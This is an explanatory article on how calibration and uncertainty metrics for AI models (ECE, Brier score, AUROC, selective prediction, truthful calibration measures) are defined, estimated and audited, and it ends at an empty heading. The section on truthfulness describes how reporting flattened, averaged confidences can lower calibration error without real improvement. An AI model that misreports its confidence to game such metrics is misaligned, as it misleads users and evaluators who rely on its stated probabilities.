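# How calibration and uncertainty metrics for AI systems are defined, reported and audited

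## Confidence, calibration and the quantities behind them

An AI system can give each answer a *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 confidence are correct. The same idea applies to weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Glenn Brier published a score for checking such forecasts in 1950, and researchers still use it on AI systems.

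Most current work concerns large language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An evaluator runs a model on a set of questions and publishes a summary, such as a calibration error of 0.05. This figure depends not only on the model but also on who marked the answers, which questions were used and how the confidence was obtained, so it means little without those details.

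### The five inputs

A calibration figure has five inputs:

1. The model's answers.
2. A confidence signal, meaning the number that the evaluator takes as the model's probability that its answer is right. Several are in common use.
3. A grader: the rule, person or other model that marks each answer right or wrong.
4. A set of questions.
5. An averaging rule, which turns many pairs of confidence and outcome into one number.

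In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability of success for each, then tried to solve them. The researchers kept 87 of the conjectures after an audit. The model's mean confidence on these was 0.617, and it solved nine (10.3%). The calibration error was 0.513 on the 87 conjectures and 0.494 on the original 100.

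Grading also affected the scores. Of the 92 conjectures that were still open when the model made its forecasts, it appeared to solve 11, but two of those solutions exploited conditions that the researchers had left out of the wording. Re-marking those two as failures raised AUROC, a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, from 0.660 to 0.718, even though the model's answers and confidences were unchanged. The model also picked the questions and kept only those where its confidence was 0.5 or above, so the study provides no evidence about confidences below 0.5.

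A benchmark needs a rule for scoring unanswered questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some models refused to quote copyrighted books, and the paper scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Dropping the refusals would have made the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better.

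### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct signal is *token probability*, the probability that the model assigns to the tokens it outputs. On a multiple-choice question an evaluator can read the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to 1, as Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, did. A longer answer needs more care. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks as the answer grows: ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. The usual remedy is *length-normalised log-probability*, which averages the logarithms over the L tokens of the answer before converting back:

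$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(t_l \mid \text{question}, t_1,\dots,t_{l-1})\right)$$

Both answers now get 0.9. This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which some papers call perplexity confidence. *MARS* (2024) points out that it no longer corresponds to a probability distribution.

Token probabilities depend on an answer's wording as well as its length. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" may be the same answer, but the model has to divide its probability between them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, objected that token probabilities therefore measure uncertainty about how to phrase a claim, when the user wants to know about the claim itself. They trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answer, such as "61%" or "medium". This is called *verbalised confidence*, and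 current models give it on request without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked for the probability either together with the answer or in a second round. They also let models choose phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full response, then gives a score from 0 to 100.

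A third approach also asks a follow-up question, but measures confidence from the probability the model assigns to a reply instead of from the reply's text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "A" as the confidence, which they called *P(True)*. Their other measure, *P(IK)*, short for "I know", is a prediction made from the question alone. The forecasts about open conjectures were also made from the question alone, though the model wrote them out as numbers.

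To measure *self-consistency*, the evaluator samples the model n times and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence, without asking a follow-up question. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the procedure in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to improve accuracy, then found that the share of agreeing samples rose and fell with accuracy on school mathematics problems. For free-text answers, the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when two answers agree.

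A model's provider may not let outsiders see token probabilities, so an auditor may be unable to use some of these signals. Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities from ten samples for this reason. Changing the signal can also change the answers. Grimbly used different prompts for token probability and verbalised confidence, and the two could produce different answers to the same question. Self-consistency changes the answers by design, because it evaluates the majority answer. On those school problems, a majority vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Two calibration figures for the same model may therefore describe different sets of answers.

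### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work follows. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can directly check calibration at every exact confidence value, because few answers, perhaps only one, will have a confidence of exactly 0.8137. Evaluators therefore group answers with similar confidence into *bins* and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

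A *reliability diagram* plots that comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew the diagram for two image classifiers. The points for an old five-layer network were close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

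The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. In the conjecture study, the bin from 0.80 to 0.89 has a mean confidence of 0.825 and a success rate of 0.375. The bin above it has a success rate of zero but contains only one conjecture, so it is weak evidence that the model does worst when it is most confident.

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the n answers:

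$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the averaging rule starts to matter. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine classified images in five bins of equal width and gets an ECE of 0.104. The same nine in ten bins give 0.176, or 0.236 if the image with a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of two neighbouring bins. Nine images is a toy case, but researchers do bin differently: ConfidenceBench has ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers, and Grimbly uses fifteen of the latter kind. All of them report the result as ECE. (Theorists also object to ECE as a definition, quite apart from the number of bins.)

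### Discrimination, the Brier score and selective prediction

Pavlovic also describes a classifier that looks at ten pictures, seven of them cats, and answers "cat" with 0.7 confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Writing $c_i$ for the confidence of answer i, and counting ties as half,

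$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

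$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is q and the model reports c, the expected score is $q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2$, which equals $(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on c, so the expected score is lowest when c equals q.

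For answers grouped by confidence, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\bar y_k$ is the accuracy of group k and $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared miscalibration. Resolution is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and it lowers the score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) states that a useful signal needs both calibration and resolution. The last term depends only on overall accuracy, so Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare. A score of 0.2 is better than random guessing with 0.5 confidence on true/false questions, which scores 0.25, but worse than random guessing with 0.25 confidence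 on four-option questions, which scores 0.1875.

In *selective prediction* the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold τ. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]}$$

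Moving τ from high to low traces the *risk–coverage curve*. With a good signal, the curve starts low and climbs as more doubtful answers are included. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) chose the threshold using labelled examples. On ImageNet, a large image collection, their method could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the time, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the classifier's top five. The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues' results is the area under a curve of selective accuracy against coverage, not AUROC.

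### Ten answers scored twice

Suppose a model gives ten answers and seven are right. Four of the five answers given at 0.9 confidence are right, as are three of the five given at 0.6.

For ECE, the first group has an accuracy of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, so its gap is 0.1. The second has no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81, for a sum of 0.85. The three right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the two wrong ones contribute 0.36 each, for a sum of 1.20. Dividing the total of 2.05 by the ten answers gives a score of 0.205.

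AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, 21 pairs in all. The right answer has the higher confidence in eight pairs and the lower in three, and the other ten are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62.

Now keep the same answers and give every one a confidence of 0.7.

| | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.7 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
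| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.21 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Error rate at 50% coverage | 20% | no threshold gives 50% |

The metrics rank the two sets of confidences differently. The constant 0.7 has the better ECE, while the original confidences have the better Brier score and AUROC. The three-part split of the Brier score explains its ranking. Uncertainty is 0.21 in both columns. For the original confidences, miscalibration adds 0.005 and resolution subtracts 0.01, while both terms are zero for the constant.

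One set of forecasts can have a better AUROC than another but a worse Brier score. In the conjecture study, the model had an AUROC of 0.714 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.103, the success rate known only afterwards, would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.093. But a constant forecast cannot help a mathematician decide which conjecture to try first. The model's inflated forecasts were of some help, because it solved 23.5% of the conjectures it rated at 0.75 or more and 7.1% of the rest.

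### What the confidence decides

Systems use confidence to decide whether to answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes *deferral* from *abstention*. In deferral, the application checks the model's confidence against a threshold after the model has answered and sends doubtful cases elsewhere. In abstention, the model itself selects "I don't know", as it was trained to do.

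The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a referral. Suppose that referring a question to a person, who is always right, carries a loss of 1 and a wrong answer carries a loss of r. The system should then answer when r(1 − c) is less than 1, that is, when its confidence c exceeds 1 − 1/r. At r = 4 the threshold is 0.75. With the original confidences from the ten-answer example, the system answers five questions, gets one wrong and refers the other five, for a total loss of 4 + 5 = 9. With a constant confidence of 0.7 it refers all ten, for a loss of 10. At r = 6 the threshold rises to 0.83. With the original confidences the system still answers the five questions at 0.9, although only 80% of those answers are right, and the loss is 6 + 5 = 11, while the constant again gives 10. Neither set of confidences is therefore better for every user. The original gives a lower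 loss when r is between 2.5 and 5, the constant gives a lower loss when r is between 5 and 10, and outside that range the two lead to the same decisions.

An operator who sets the threshold from costs in this way relies on calibration. An operator with labelled examples can instead find the threshold by trial, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, and then only the ranking matters. Neither method considers what happens after a referral. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, objects that a deferral rate on its own "says nothing about what happens to deferred cases".

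Poor ranking is also harder to fix than poor calibration. Grimbly tested seven models on exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. Each model answered the questions it was most confident about first, stopping before its error rate exceeded its own error rate in English. On average, the models could answer 7.6% of the questions within this limit. Rescaling the confidences separately for each language lowered the ECE but left that share unchanged, because it kept the answers in the same order. A provider could therefore truthfully report the improved ECE while a person still had to handle the other 92% of questions.

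## What theory says a calibration error means

An ECE of 0.05 on ten answers describes those ten answers. Someone deciding whether to use a model wants to know about the answers it will give later, so theorists define the error over an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind:

$$\text{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(\text{right}\mid c)-c\bigr|$$

Here c is the model's confidence, P(right | c) is the share of right answers among all answers with exactly that confidence, and 𝔼 averages over questions. This error is a *population* quantity, and the binned figure that evaluators publish is a rough estimate of it. Within a bin, overconfidence at one value can cancel underconfidence at another, so with unlimited data the binned error is never larger than the population error and is often smaller. On a small sample, however, chance differences push the estimate up. The population error also has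 a flaw that more data would not remove.

### A small shift and a large jump

ECE is *discontinuous*, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in a model's confidences can change its ECE by a large amount. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example of the following kind. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and its confidence is always 0.5, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence rises to 0.51 on the right answers and falls to 0.49 on the wrong ones, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.49 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.49. The ECE would still jump to nearly 0.5 if the shift were smaller. Yet the new confidences carry more information than the old ones, because anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

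Binning does not fix this. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an error of 0.49. With five equal-width bins, both groups fall in the middle bin and the error is zero.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly where the jumps occur. ECE is continuous at a model only if it equals the average distance, question by question, between the model's confidence and its true chance of being right. The model that always reports 0.5 fails this test because its ECE is zero, while the true chance on each question is 0 or 1, making the average distance 0.5. If there are finitely many possible inputs, a jump also requires a tie, where the model gives two or more inputs the same confidence. A language model that states its confidence in round numbers produces ties all the time, even though they occur in a vanishing fraction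 of the possible ways to assign confidences. With a continuous range of inputs, ECE can jump even without ties.

### Continuous replacements

Błasiok and colleagues proposed to start from a different quantity, the *distance from calibration*. It is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|g(x)-f(x)|$$

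Here f(x) is the model's confidence on question x, and g ranges over all perfectly calibrated ways of assigning confidences. For the model that reports 0.49 and 0.51, the nearest calibrated assignment is 0.5 for every question, so the distance is 0.01. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that changing the confidences by some average amount changes the distance by at most that amount.

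The distance is difficult to use directly. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The distance also depends on which question received which confidence, while calibration measures normally use only the pairs of confidence and outcome. Błasiok and colleagues constructed two situations that produce identical pairs but have distances of order α and α². If α is 0.1, the same pairs could come from a model with a distance of about 0.1 or about 0.01. No measure computed from the pairs alone can narrow this range in general.

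Some measures, such as the *smooth calibration error*, do as well as that limit allows. ECE is the largest average of weight × (outcome − confidence) that can be obtained by assigning each confidence value a weight between −1 and 1. In the example, the best weights are −1 at 0.49 and +1 at 0.51, which give an ECE of 0.49. The smooth version also requires the weights at any two confidence values to differ by no more than the values themselves do. The two weights in the example can then differ by only 0.02, which lowers the maximum to 0.0049.

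Evaluators who want to keep their bins can also correct the binned error by adding the width of the widest bin. Błasiok and colleagues proved that this sum is never less than the distance from calibration. With ten bins of equal width, a binned error of 0.05 therefore means the distance is at most 0.15, ignoring sampling error. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend shifting the bin boundaries by a random amount.

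Other repairs smooth ECE itself. *SmoothECE*, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, averages the differences between outcome and confidence over neighbouring confidence values, using a bell-shaped weighting. The method sets the width of the bell equal to the resulting error, so the evaluator does not have to choose it (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses smoothed reliability diagrams of this kind for language models, but with a fixed width of 0.05.

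Chidambaram and colleagues' version is *logit-smoothed ECE*. It converts each confidence c to its logit, log(c/(1 − c)), adds random noise, converts the result back and computes the ECE of the noisy confidences. With enough noise, the noisy confidences of the answers at 0.49 and 0.51 overlap almost completely. A noisy value near 0.5 is then about equally likely to belong to a right or a wrong answer, so the error stays near zero.

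| | 0.5 throughout | 0.49 on wrong answers, 0.51 on right |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, five equal bins | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.2401 |

Chidambaram and colleagues then tested whether this matters for models that people use. They varied the number of bins from 1 to 100, using three pre-trained networks for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image collections and six kinds of network for ImageNet. Binned ECE hardly changed and stayed close to the logit-smoothed version. On the CIFAR collections, the number of bins did not affect which network looked best calibrated. Their explanation is that noise in the data and in training keeps real models away from the points where ECE jumps. They add that the evaluation was not comprehensive, and it included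 no language models.

### What continuity costs

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the jump in ECE is a useful warning. A model is right 75% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.75. Its confidence then drops to 0.74 on the right answers and rises to 0.76 on the wrong ones. The distance from calibration is at most 0.01, but a user who accepts answers at 0.75 or above now accepts every wrong answer and refuses every right one. If the loss is 0.75 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.25 for refusing a right one, which makes 0.75 the correct threshold, the average loss doubles from 0.1875 to 0.375. ECE rises from 0 to 0.385.

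A user who takes the confidences at face value loses, on average, at most the ECE more than someone who makes the best possible use of the same confidences. The distance gives no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues proposed a compromise, the *cutoff calibration error*. For each range of confidences, such as 0.75 and above, an evaluator adds up outcome minus confidence over the answers in the range and divides by the total number of answers. The error is the largest absolute value over all ranges, which is 0.195 in the last example. It limits how much more the user loses than someone who may rescale the confidences but must keep their order. Unlike the population ECE, it can be estimated from an ordinary sample.

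Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that restricting the comparison to order-preserving changes is arbitrary and weakens the guarantee. They also prove that no measure can both protect every user who takes confidences at face value and shrink to zero on large samples from a calibrated model. If each confidence value occurs only once, a different action would, in hindsight, have been better for many of them. In their solution, the user rounds the confidence before acting on it, and their measure then limits the loss relative to every alternative. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also claims both properties for an error based on ranks.

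### Proper scoring rules and the parts of the Brier score

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, avoids the jump. In the table above, the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2401, because the confidences are slightly more informative. Another common proper rule is the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

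The Brier score also has a meaning in terms of decisions. Consider a user with threshold τ, who loses τ by accepting a wrong answer and 1 − τ by refusing a right one. A wrong answer with confidence c gets past every threshold up to c, and a right one fails at every threshold above c. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the losses are

$$\int_0^c \tau\,d\tau=\frac{c^2}{2}\quad\text{(wrong)}\qquad\qquad \int_c^1(1-\tau)\,d\tau=\frac{(1-c)^2}{2}\quad\text{(right)}$$

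These are half the answer's contributions to the Brier score. The score is therefore twice the average loss across users, with every possible threshold weighted equally. Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently, a result that Rossellini and colleagues take from Mark Schervish's 1989 work.

Błasiok and colleagues do not count proper scores as calibration measures, because a perfectly calibrated model can have a poor score. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. Splitting the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty isolates miscalibration in the reliability term. In the ten-answer example the split was 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205, so miscalibration contributed only 0.005 to the score.

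*Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which two forecasters' Brier scores differ only because of resolution. It rains only on odd days. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, so both have a reliability of 0, and uncertainty is 0.25 in each case. The first has a resolution of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0, while the second has a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25.

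Reliability and resolution are less stable than the Brier score itself. When the constant confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.49 for some answers and 0.51 for others, reliability jumps from 0 to 0.2401 and resolution from 0 to 0.25, but the Brier score hardly changes because the two jumps nearly cancel. If every answer has its own confidence value, reliability equals the whole Brier score because resolution and uncertainty cancel exactly. An evaluator can avoid this by grouping answers into bins, but reliability then depends on the choice of bins, as ECE does. If a bin mixes different confidences, the three parts may no longer add up to the Brier score.

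### When a calibration measure rewards misreporting

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure *truthful* if a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. It studied forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast, and found that every existing calibration measure was far from truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) showed that the problem also arises when an evaluator scores all the answers together, as in a benchmark.

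In their example, the true chances all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster, who reports these true chances, uses each confidence value only once. The observed frequency at each value is therefore 0 or 1, and the ECE without bins is at least 1/3 however large the sample. If a forecaster always says 0.5, the ECE shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. On a large sample, even a forecaster who always says slightly more than 0.5 gets a lower ECE than the honest one, despite being miscalibrated.

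Binning reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Take 1,000 answers whose true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten equal bins, the honest forecaster can expect an ECE of about 0.03 from chance alone, while a forecaster that always reports 0.5 can expect about 0.01. Smoothing does not remove the advantage either. Hartline and colleagues proved that replacing every confidence with the average confidence never increases ECE, its binned forms, smooth calibration error or distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. A provider that competes on any of these metrics alone can therefore report its average confidence for every answer without worsening its score.

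Their remedy, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, splits the confidences into two bins at a random point q:

$$\text{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,c_i<q}(c_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge q}(c_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

Unlike the usual squared version of binned ECE, this metric does not divide each bin's total by the number of answers in the bin. That division makes small bins noisier and so rewards a forecaster who puts every answer in one large bin. Without it, chance adds the same expected amount to the error whatever the forecaster reports, $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the true chance for answer i. Only real miscalibration can raise the expected error above that amount, so honest reporting is optimal.

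The theory also limits how many good properties one measure can have. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) proved that any measure that limits users' losses and stays small for calibrated forecasters must be both discontinuous and untruthful, unless the setting includes some smoothing. Approximate truthfulness is easier to get. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) obtains it by subtracting an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure.

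### Top-answer, class-wise and full calibration

So far, each answer has had one confidence score. On a multiple-choice question, a model can assign a probability to every option, and calibration can then mean three things.

- *Full calibration* concerns the whole list of probabilities. Among questions where the model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to options A, B and C, those options are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.
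- *Class-wise calibration* takes one option at a time. Whenever the model gives B a probability of 0.3, B is right 30% of the time, whatever the other probabilities are.
- *Top-answer calibration*, which papers often call confidence calibration, looks only at the option with the highest probability. When that probability is 0.6, the option is right 60% of the time.

Full calibration implies both classwise and top-answer calibration, but top-answer calibration can hide errors in individual classes. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, always with 0.7 confidence, and says yes half the time. If its "yes" answers are right 80% of the time and its "no" answers 60%, it is right 70% of the time overall, so its top answers are calibrated. But its confidence is too low when it says yes and too high when it says no. Free-text answers usually come with only one confidence to check, so evaluators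 measure top-answer calibration.

*Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) extends truthful measures to many classes. It proves that averaging a truthful two-outcome measure over the classes keeps it truthful. Applying the same measure to the top answer does not, because a forecaster can change which option the evaluator grades by changing the reported probabilities. Suppose there are 100 classes. An honest forecaster reports the true chances, 0.95 for one class and 0.05 for another, while an uninformative one reports 0.01 for every class. With a squared top-answer error on n questions, the paper's formulas give an expected error of 0.0475/n for the honest forecaster and 0.0099/n for the uninformative one, so the uninformative one looks almost five times better. With the class-wise version, the honest forecaster's error is about a tenth of the other's.

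They also tested the measures on six image networks, saved at many points during training on CIFAR-100. They first corrected each saved network's confidences by *temperature scaling*, which divides the logits by one fitted number. Ordinary top-answer ECE was higher for the more accurate networks with 20 bins but lower with 2,000. The truthful class-wise error gave much the same ranking with both bin counts.

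This seems to contradict Chidambaram and colleagues, who found that the number of bins hardly mattered, but two differences in set-up probably explain it. Lu and colleagues compared networks they had already recalibrated, so much of the remaining error was due to chance, while Chidambaram and colleagues used pre-trained networks without recalibrating them. Lu and colleagues also used 2,000 bins for 10,000 test images, which leaves five images per bin, while Chidambaram and colleagues used at most 100 bins. Binned ECE is therefore more reliable for distinguishing a badly calibrated model from a well-calibrated one than for ranking several well-calibrated models.

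The truthful measure is stable, but it ranks nearly calibrated models largely by Brier score. This is because its expected value for a perfectly calibrated model, as Lu and colleagues showed, is the Brier score multiplied by a constant that depends only on the numbers of classes and questions. Unlike the Brier score, the measure falls to zero for a calibrated model as the sample grows.

### A calibration error alone, or a proper score with its parts

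The case for reporting a calibration error by itself is that it measures how literally a user can take a stated "80%". The error is in units of probability, and a reliability diagram shows which confidence levels contribute to it. A calibrated model has a population calibration error of zero on hard and easy questions alike, whereas its Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. The guarantee on decision losses also applies directly to ECE. The Brier score, by contrast, averages over thresholds that a particular user may never apply, such as 0.3 for a hospital that accepts only answers with confidence above 0.95.

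A constant forecaster, which always gives the same probability, may be perfectly calibrated and still useless for decisions, as *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) notes. This problem doesn't show up in a calibration error, but it does show up as a resolution of zero. That is a reason to report a proper score with its components, including reliability and resolution. The reliability term still measures calibration, so the fuller report loses little. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes a similar argument about diagrams. It compares two recalibration methods, and the comparison was much harder to read from SmoothECE plots, which leave out *sharpness*, a quantity related to resolution.

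Calibration error is less suitable for comparing models, since it can improve while their confidences become less useful. It is more directly relevant when users act on the percentages a single model states, provided that the evaluator reports the bins or smoothing used.

### From theorems to real models

One constructed example proves that ECE can jump. How often real models come close to a point where it jumps has to be measured, and the evidence from image classifiers may not carry over to language models that state round numbers. Similarly, the truthfulness results prove that there is an incentive to flatten confidences, because doing so can lower a calibration error, but they don't show that any provider has done it.

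The guarantees also assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions users will ask, so a limit on losses computed from exam questions does not cover a clinic's patients. A second assumption is that the answers are marked correctly. None of the three metrics (ECE, SmoothECE and the Brier score) would have revealed the two wrongly marked answers in the study of open conjectures.

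## What theory says about the amount of data an audit needs

A published calibration error is computed from a limited number of answers, so it differs from the population error even if the test questions are a random sample and the grader makes no mistakes. An auditor needs to know how large the difference could be, and how many *labelled* answers (answers marked right or wrong) would make it small enough.

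### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.8 confidence, and its true accuracy at that confidence is also 0.8. The true gap is zero, but a sample will rarely contain exactly 80 right answers. With 84 right the gap is +0.04, and with 76 it is −0.04. Over many samples these would cancel, but ECE takes absolute values, so both count as 0.04. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this *folding bias*, because the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. If a bin has no true gap and its measured gap has standard error σ, the average absolute gap is

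$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Here σ is 0.04, so chance alone contributes about 0.032. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. In one of their examples, a true gap of 0.010 gives an average measured gap of 0.025, while a true gap of 0.045 gives 0.047.

For n answers with confidences near p, spread equally over B bins, a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an expected ECE of roughly

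$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}$$

ConfidenceBench has 200 questions and ten bins. With confidences near 0.8 and equally full bins, the formula gives 0.07, so an ECE of 0.07 on a test of that size is compatible with perfect calibration.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, then generated artificial answers from models whose true calibration error they knew. In one simulation the true error was zero. They drew 200 answers, computed the error with 15 bins of equal width, and repeated this a million times. The measured error was consistently well above zero. (They averaged squared gaps and took the square root, which creates an upward bias for the same reason.)

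The estimated calibration error can be too low when bins are wide, because opposite errors cancel, or too high when bins are narrow, because each holds few answers and this adds noise. In the simulations, the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of answers consistently gave less bias than bins of equal width, because image classifiers give most of their answers at high confidence, which leaves the lower equal-width bins almost empty.

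One correction, which Roelofs and colleagues take from two 2012 papers on weather and climate forecasts, estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. Their own adaptive method starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. It assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence. The subtraction worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and the adaptive method worked better for realistic ones. When they used the metrics to choose among three recalibration methods for ten classifiers, ordinary binned ECE led to the best choice three times and the adaptive version seven times.

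Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimate the true error as the value that would, on average, produce the measured one. If the measured error is below what chance alone would give, they set the estimate to zero. In their simulations, the version that shrinks all the gaps by one common factor removed the most bias, but it could make the estimate slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove.

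### How fast the estimate improves

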